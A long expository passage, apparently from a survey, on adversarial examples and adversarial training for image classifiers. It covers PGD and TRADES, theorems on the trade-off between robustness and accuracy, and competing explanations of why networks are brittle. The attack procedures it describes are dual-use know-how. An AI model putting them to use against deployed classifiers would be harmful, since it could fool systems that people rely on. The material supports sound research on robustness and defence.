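For neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the worst-case perturbation with a single gradient step and trained on an equal mixture of original and perturbed digits. The network's error rate under the same one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left error rates of 86% to 90%. Training on the perturbed digits also cut the error rate on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, so at this stage robustness seemed to improve accuracy slightly.

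In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with a stronger search, and researchers now usually mean this version when they write "adversarial training". On CIFAR-10 the loop was:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. Move each one to a random point in its L∞ ball, with ε = 8/255.
3. Take seven projected gradient steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss.
4. Compute how the loss on the perturbed photographs depends on the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
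5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, even though the worst perturbations change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily in the experiments.

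Most of the computation goes into the attack, because each of its gradient steps runs the network forwards and backwards. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the ten-step attack now in common use takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

This loop produced the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

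Small networks lost much more accuracy. Some of the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the strong attack ended up giving every digit the same label, although networks of that size classified well after ordinary training. A decision boundary that has to avoid a whole ball around every training image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke later proved a related result, the law of robustness. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that fitting the training data with a smooth function can take far more weights than fitting it without requiring smoothness. Under certain assumptions about the data, the number of weights needed for a smooth fit is at least on the order of the number of examples times the number of values in each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, that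 product is about 154 million.

### What has changed since 2017

Newer networks have surpassed those accuracies. The training objective has changed little, but developers now use much more data and larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on seven generated images for every real photograph. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack, close to the record network's 93.7% and 73.7%.

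*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses an image generator's internal representations as a training signal, in addition to generated data, and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together, so much of the eight-point loss in 2017 must have come from the amount of data, network size and training recipe. But robust models are still less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are close to 100%. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as "hard to handle".

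All of these results are observations from particular datasets and training methods. They use the corrupted-instance criterion, which compares a network's answer with the original image's label. Researchers need a proof to claim that robustness must reduce accuracy.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave such a proof for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They had noticed that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets. This made them doubt that a shortage of data fully explained the drop.

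Their task resembles the one with strong and weak clues that Tramèr and Boneh later analysed. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. As in Tramèr and Boneh's task, an attacker can reverse the weak features. Doing so within an L∞ limit of 0.06 reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

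Could a cleverer classifier combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures? Tsipras and colleagues proved that it couldn't. If the attacker's limit is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean error rate of e satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ e · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
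| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

This happens because the attacker can disguise typical inputs as exceptions. In 5% of inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features point to the correct label. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier has to get at least four fifths of these exceptions right by following the weak features. But when the attacker shifts the weak features of a typical input, the result has the same distribution as the exceptions with the opposite label. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of the disguised inputs right, which is 19% of all inputs, since typical inputs make up 95% of the total.

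*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it applies to every classifier, however complex and however much data it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes an informal version of the theorem.

The theorem depends on the corrupted-instance criterion. After the attack, the most likely label for the altered input is the opposite of the original label. If "true label" means the most likely label, a classifier that always picks it makes no errors under the error-region criterion, and the conflict disappears.

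### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error rate into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The equation is exact because an attack can succeed only on an input that the classifier already mislabels or one that the attacker can push across the boundary.

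In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested CIFAR-10 networks with a ten-step attack at the usual perturbation limit. Their results were as follows.

| Training method | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.2% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 16.5% | 40.0% | 56.5% |
| TRADES | 15.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% |

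Adversarial training raised ordinary error by ten points and lowered boundary error by 54. A stronger attack would find more boundary errors but leave the ordinary error unchanged.

TRADES is the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on their equation:

minimise over θ: the average of [loss at x + β · the largest difference between the outputs at x and x + δ]

The difference term penalises changes in prediction without using the correct label, while the ordinary loss trains the network to be accurate. A developer can therefore choose how much accuracy to give up by setting β. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large β pushes the network towards the same answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points above earlier defences, and Bartoldson and colleagues still used the TRADES loss for their record network.

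Zhang and colleagues also gave an example of a severe conflict, in which the numbers from 0 to 1 are divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. Every input is within ε of a boundary, so a perfect classifier has a robust error of 100%, while one that always outputs "positive" has a robust error of only 50%. As in the earlier examples with balls that are too large, this happens because the attacker can change the true label while the score still uses the original one.

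Liu connects the criteria with a formula for balanced problems. If A is clean accuracy and S is the share of answers that stay the same after a perturbation, then with two classes

robust accuracy = A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S)

With A at 90% and S at 80%, the formula gives a robust accuracy of 74%. If S is only 40%, raising A from 60% to 90% lowers robust accuracy from 48% to 42%, because most correct answers become wrong. The formula holds only if wrong answers flip as often as right ones. That may be reasonable for random noise, but an attacker has no reason to correct a network's mistakes.

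### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues replied that real images do not resemble these artificial tasks. They measured the L∞ distance between every training image and the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps cannot make images from different classes identical. SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, had the smallest distance of any dataset they measured, at 24 steps after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

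They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. Suppose images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat by less than r, the result is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class. The classifier still labels it correctly, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. All three failure criteria agree in this case if the true label stays the same within the ball.

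The proof is sound, but the measurements support it less than they seem to. The theorem depends on the distance between whole classes, including photographs that nobody has taken, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples. Even the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass Yang and colleagues' test. If someone drew 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far above the attacker's limit of 0.06. Points in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually far apart, whether or not their classes overlap.

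Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that people are accurate on many of these tasks and are hardly affected by small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that some networks score higher than people on certain benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust network would have to give up that advantage.

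Yang and colleagues' experiments offer a more practical explanation of the lost accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was accurate and robust on its training photographs, but much less so on new ones. It labelled 99.8% of the training photographs correctly, and 93.5% under attack. On test photographs, it labelled 83.5% correctly, and 43.5% under attack.

Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network on SVHN from 54.4% to 62.4%. It also raised that network's clean accuracy to 94.1%, within three points of an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the best robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy was still nine points below that of ordinary training.

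### How much data robust learning needs

A gap between training and test results suggests a shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, even when an accurate and robust classifier exists. In the paper's task, each feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, but every value is noisy and the learner does not know which class has the +1 average for each feature.

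With 10,000 features, noise with a standard deviation of 5, and ε = 0.5, a learner given one example labelled +1 can use that example's features as its weights. This classifies about 99.99% of new inputs correctly, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel out. But an attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in logistic regression, and the errors add up in that norm. The absolute weights sum to about 40,700, so the attacker removes about 20,300 from a margin that averages 10,000, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples makes the weights less noisy, so the sum of their absolute values falls to about 15,100. The attacker then removes only 7,500, and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

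In the theorem, the noise grows with the number of features n, but slowly enough that training on one example still gives 99% clean accuracy. No learning method can get robust accuracy much above 50% from fewer than about ε²√n / log n examples. With 100 times as many features, this minimum is nearly ten times as large. The attacker in the numerical example is too weak to change which class is more likely, so these failures count under all three criteria.

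The result depends heavily on the data. When features can only be +1 or −1, rounding the inputs undoes the attack, as it does on MNIST, so one training example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why MNIST is so much easier than CIFAR-10.

In other tasks, collecting enough extra data may be impractical. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a family of tasks in which one feature's sign always gives the label, so ordinary learning is easy. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but it relies on an arbitrary rule that assigns a label to each corner of a high-dimensional cube. A 30-dimensional cube has about a billion corners, and knowing the label at one doesn't help predict the labels at the others. This is a strong answer to Yang and colleagues because it shows that a robust and accurate classifier can exist but be impractical to learn.

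Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, seem to prove the opposite, that robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. For both, the number of examples needed to guarantee success on every possible distribution grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a class of classifiers is. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reports a similar result.

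The two findings are compatible. The VC dimension of linear classifiers is roughly the number of features, so with 10,000 features the guarantee allows for on the order of 10,000 examples. Schmidt and colleagues' task is unusually easy for an ordinary learner, which needs one example. A robust learner needs more, but still far fewer than the guarantee allows.

The guarantee also does not apply to adversarial training as developers practise it. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite earlier work showing that a learner who only minimises the worst-case training error can fail, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. Their own method trains a separate classifier on every subset of the training data and combines the predictions by vote. With m examples that means 2^m classifiers, so the method is useful for the proof but not yet practical. It is also guaranteed only to approach the best achievable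 robust error, which is still 5% in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

### Limits on the loss of accuracy

Morris and colleagues ask how far robust training can move the boundary between two classes if the classifier's shape is unrestricted. They compare the classifier with the lowest ordinary error to the one with the lowest robust error. The distance between their boundaries is at most a constant times ε, the attacker's limit, if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The robust classifier therefore approaches the most accurate one as ε shrinks.

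The theorem does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because it assumes that the density of each class varies continuously, and their reliable feature takes only two values. It is also hard to apply to photographs. Its constant can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The version for finite data may need up to 1/ε^(3d) examples in d dimensions. With ε = 0.1, that is a million examples in two dimensions and a billion in three.

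Even when classes are smooth and bell-shaped, adversarial training at a fixed ε can lower clean accuracy by a fixed amount that unlimited data does not recover. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds this loss, except in a special case, in a simplified form of the networks behind language models.

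## Why networks are sensitive to small changes

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, but researchers don't agree on why ordinary training makes networks so sensitive. The main explanations attribute the sensitivity to the arithmetic of inputs with thousands of numbers, the training data, how a network stores information, or the shape of the regions it assigns to each label. Several of these explanations could be partly right.

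### Many tiny changes add up

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are sensitive to small changes because they are too linear, whereas researchers had first suspected that they were too nonlinear. If an attacker can change each input value by at most ε (an L∞ limit), they can move the score of a linear model, such as logistic regression, by up to ε‖w‖₁, where w is the model's weight vector. With n input values and an average absolute weight of m, this equals εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score can move by about 0.96, an average of about 0.0003 per input value. If the weights are equal in size, changes of ε with random signs typically move the score by only about 0.017 because they mostly cancel.

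Designers make neural networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. A ReLU neuron, for example, is linear on either side of zero. If near-linearity makes networks sensitive to small changes, an attack that treats the network as linear should work. The fast gradient sign method is such an attack, and it often works. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and the network then labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The method also fooled a shallow linear classifier on 99.9% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, so the problem requires neither depth nor nonlinearity.

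But a shift of 0.96 changes the prediction only if the original score is close to the boundary. The original score is also a sum of 3,072 terms, and if it were 20, the attack would fail. Linear models can also be fairly robust. In the earlier logistic regression example, a classifier with one large weight withstood the attack better than one with four smaller weights. Linearity explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training produces weights that match human perception so poorly.

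The linear explanation also does not fully fit real networks. Salvatore and colleagues object that it does not explain why multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, since the best attack direction for a linear model never changes. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

### A theorem about untrained networks

The linear argument can be turned into a proof for networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* considers a convolutional network that gives one of two answers, depending on whether its output is above or below zero. For any fixed input x with values between −1 and 1, the paper proves that a single gradient step of bounded length has at least a 95% chance of changing the answer. If most of the values are not close to zero, that length is on the order of ‖x‖/√d,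 where d is the number of values. When d is 3,072, 1/√d is 1.8%, but the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant that depends on the architecture.

The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output is at most a in size, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope along the attacker's path is therefore at least 2C/3, and moving the full distance changes the output by at least

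(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

This is more than a, so the output crosses zero. If a and C are both 1, the attacker moves a distance of 2, while an image with 3,072 values near 1 or −1 has a length of about 55. The network is close enough to linear over this short distance for the attack to succeed.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The network has a fixed number of layers, the layers do not widen much from one to the next, and the activation function is smooth, which rules out ReLU. Most importantly, the network is untrained, so the theorem is about changing its prediction, not about making a correct prediction wrong. The theorem suggests that networks are sensitive before training begins, but it does not show that they must remain so after training, and adversarial training removes at least part of the sensitivity.

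### Brittle patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the cause lies in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is

- ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ above 0;
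- γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ, for some γ above 0, when an attacker chooses the worst allowed δ for each image and y·f(x + δ) replaces y·f(x).

A non-robust feature, the brittle kind of pattern described earlier, is useful but not robustly useful.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds of feature. Its reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The average of its 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of about 0.95 after scaling. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.06 can lower the usefulness of the reliable feature only to 0.84, but can lower that of the average to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not penalize reliance on the weak features.

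If this explains adversarial examples, removing the non-robust features from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

1. Adversarially train a network with an L2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training photograph x, pick another training photograph at random as a starting point.
3. Alter the starting photograph until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to x.
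4. Give the altered photograph the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test photographs.

The starting photograph is random, so anything in it that the robust network does not use is unrelated to the label. As a control, they made another set of images using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
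|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The network in the third row became partly robust without training on any adversarial examples, but it still did much worse than the adversarially trained network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found an even larger gap. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, their new network was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks again seemed to use non-robust features, so the procedure had probably not removed all of those features.

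### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment did the reverse and made the non-robust features the only useful guide to the label:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "frog".
2. Alter the photograph by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network labels it "frog".
3. Store it with the label "frog", although a person still sees a dog.
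4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, the new labels were random. In the other, every class received the next label on the list, so all the dogs were labeled "frog" and all the frogs "horse". The ImageNet test used nine broad groups of animals.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
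|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks learned to classify ordinary photographs even though nearly every label in the altered training sets looks wrong to a person. Guessing would score about 10% or 11%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

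In the version with random labels, the network might have learned from faint traces of a visible frog added by the attack. The other version rules this out, because a network that had learned from what people see would label a photograph of a dog "frog", and its accuracy would be close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs.

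On this account, brittleness is primarily a property of patterns in the data, and what counts as brittle depends on how people measure change. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a shift of 0.06 is small for any single weak feature but is six standard deviations for the average of those features. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, that vulnerability comes from this mismatch between two ways of measuring distance, and that adversarial training produces a mixture of the two.

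The explanation also accounts for transfer, because networks trained separately on similar photographs are likely to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with one network. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture.

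### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In a published response, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not use such patterns. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the photograph slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten other networks and searched for changes that made the target network give the wrong label while those ten kept the right one.

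At an L∞ limit of 8/255, this attack fooled the target on 98.6% of attempts, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But its images made a newly trained network give the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the next label on the list. A new network trained on PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while one trained on the new attack's images reached 2.5%. The second network had mostly learned what a person would have learned from the labels, such as to call dogs frogs.

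Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with pixel values close to −1 or 1, slight noise, and the wrong label on 10% of the training images. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a network had trained on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of their labels, a change of 0.01 reversed almost all its predictions on new images. The network was still robust after its first pass through the training data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to make abrupt exceptions to the rule separating black from white, and these left the boundary between its two classes close to nearly every image.

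Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that these features would remain even if every bug were fixed. They also noted that adversarial examples from which a model learns nothing useful don't transfer between models either, which fits their account of transfer.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. For each network under attack, they trained four copies from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output on the original and altered photographs. A score of 1 means that the output changed as much as it normally differs between real photographs of the two classes, so the attack probably used a feature of the data. A score near 0 means that the copies' output hardly changed, and the researchers call such an example an adversarial bug. The table shows the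 results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

| L∞ limit | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs therefore account for most of the successes of a very weak attack and almost none at the standard limit. But the table covers only the examples PGD finds, so it does not rule out bugs that PGD misses. For nearly every image, Nakkiran's attack found examples at 8/255 that do not transfer.

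The two kinds respond to different remedies, which is the best evidence that they are different. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly, raised accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. The share of bugs among the attacks that still succeeded fell to 27.8%. But manipulating the features took an average L∞ change of 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

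The score depends on the copies having learned the same features as the original. If one network learned a real pattern that the others missed, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug.

### More features than dimensions

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network, where "feature" has a slightly different meaning. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and a feature is a direction in the space of such lists, for example one that represents whiskers. A layer with 512 numbers can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that by using directions that are not all at right angles, which researchers call superposition. The last layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers.

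The overlaps cause false readings:

reading of feature j = its own strength + the sum over all other features of (strength × overlap with j)

An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum is usually small. Suppose "whiskers" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 other features. An image that activates one of these at a strength of 1 produces a false reading of 0.1, which is small enough to ignore. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 produces a false reading of 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as strong as the reading from real whiskers. Many small effects add up, as in the linear explanation, but here they add up inside the network.

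Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then rebuild them. The more often the 100 numbers were zero, the more features the networks packed in, and the more vulnerable they generally became. Adversarial training had the opposite effect. In one comparison, features overlapped twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one. The arrangement of the features also mattered, because vulnerability dropped when a network stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

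Researchers cannot directly measure or control superposition in full-sized networks. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 than on the ordinary one, as expected if the robust versions have less superposition. The evidence is indirect, since a robust network's activations might be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer ways. PGD images activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images. Images from the one-step attack activated only 128, so a successful attack probably doesn't require a large increase.

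In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise more classes than the middle layer had dimensions, then calculated from the weights which adversarial perturbation should work best. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched these predictions, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. The match is less impressive because the networks were linear, and for a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient that PGD follows anyway.

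Stevinson and colleagues found that only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks that arranged their features differently, while 98% transferred when the arrangements were similar. The arrangement depends on which inputs tend to occur together in the training data, which may explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses. They describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. The linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s illustrates why it isn't necessary. It computes a single score, so nothing in it can overlap, yet it failed on 99% of attacked digits.

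### Regions that spread through the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues published a geometric explanation in March 2026. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all images to which the network gives that label with a probability above 90%. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives "cat" a probability above 90%. Then they use two measures to estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy.

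The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main axes, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For example, variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2. The other measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for the networks.

| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
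|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that an ordinary network confidently gives one label | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The space itself has 3,072 dimensions. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's set for one label filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similar results, even when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

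Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set spread through so many dimensions must come close to every image. In their simple model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions and the image is a random point. The average squared distance between them is at least (D − d)/6, a bound of about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. The ellipsoid's limited size adds to the distance, and in their simulations the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as d increased.

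A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the longest change allowed under the standard CIFAR-10 limit has an L2 length of 1.74. The model therefore gives the right trend but places the set too far away for an attack within that limit to reach.

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and robust accuracy rose as the number of dimensions fell. The squared distance from random noise to the set also rose, from nearly zero to about 600. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise to a person. However, a few from the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and these came from the labels with the fewest dimensions.

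It is harder to say what causes what. Every sample starts as random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network is so sensitive that a tiny change makes it classify the noise as a cat, the samples will still be mostly noise, and their participation ratio will be close to 3,072. The high ratio could then be a result of the sensitivity instead of its cause. The experiment does not settle this, because nobody trained the 18 networks specifically to have fewer dimensions.

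Several older theorems use the dimension of the data to show that inputs lie close to mistakes. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent values from a standard normal distribution, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. By the inequality behind the earlier noise calculation, at least 99% of inputs then lie within an L2 distance of 4.65 of a mistake, although a typical input has a length of about 55. This holds for any classifier with this error rate. But real photographs are not distributed this way, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that such theorems cannot fully explain what happens in practice, where researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers.

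### Errors, or regularities that people cannot see?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks about the nature of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. These features help to classify new photographs, so they are not just noise. They could be real properties of dogs and frogs that people cannot see. In the same way, plumage that looks dull to us may be a striking display to the many birds that have an extra type of colour receptor.

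Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A stone is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so we can't choose between the words for predictions on the evidence alone. Goodman thought that we prefer "green" out of habit, and W. V. Quine added that evolution had shaped the habit. A neural network has no such history, and if it predicts well with patterns that mean nothing to people, people's patterns aren't obviously better.

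A third possibility is that non-robust features are artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is useful because it shows where the light is coming from, but the lens produces it as much as the scene does, and it would be a mistake to take it for an object. Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes what it is supposed to predict. Adversarial examples transfer between architectures, which is some evidence that non-robust features pass the first check, although those architectures are similar enough to share artifacts.

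Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on relabelled photographs, so that it learned mainly non-robust features, and tested it on images built to contain only the features that a robust network uses. It scored 23.4% on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. In a stricter version, where the visible features pointed to wrong labels during training, it scored 14.3%.

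Springer and colleagues conclude that robust and non-robust features are entangled. But they built their test images with the same procedure that Crawford and colleagues say leaves non-robust features in the images, and those features could account for at least some of the score.

The meaning of "brittle" depends on what adversarial examples exploit. If an example exploits a quirk of one trained network, brittleness is a defect that better training might remove. If it exploits a real regularity, the network's use of it is justified, and "brittle" describes how easily someone can alter the pattern without people noticing. A bird that chose its mate by colours invisible to us could be fooled by paint we could not see, but we would hardly call its eyesight brittle. If the pattern is an artifact, the brittleness comes from combining a particular design with particular data, and a different design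 might not have it.

Buckner adds that whether a pattern counts as an artifact depends on what the network is used for. Software that sorts holiday photographs needs to sort them as the people viewing them would, so a pattern that nobody can see is a liability even if it predicts well. Predictions of how proteins fold don't need to match human judgment in this way.

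## How the small-change definition directed research

For years, most researchers measured brittleness on one problem, although they studied it in systems as different as photo sorters and military sensors. They took photographs that a network labelled correctly, allowed any change within an ε-ball, and counted the network's mistakes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used this setup, although many never stated it clearly.

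Nobody seems to have counted the papers on this problem since then. The closest figure comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. That is about 270 a month, but the count includes work on stealing private data and tampering with training sets.

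### Why the ε-ball became the standard problem

Researchers don't have to label altered images that stay within the ball around the original image, because they can assume that the original label still applies. They can't assume this for every crop or new background, and no known function can determine whether an altered picture still shows the same thing, so a researcher who allowed such changes would need people to check the results.

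The ball is also easy to describe in a formula, so gradient attacks can search it and verifiers can prove results about it. Neither method works directly on a set defined by human judgment, such as every version of a film that a viewer would still enjoy. Because the result is a single percentage, researchers can easily claim an improvement over the previous paper, and RobustBench later ranked such results on a public leaderboard.

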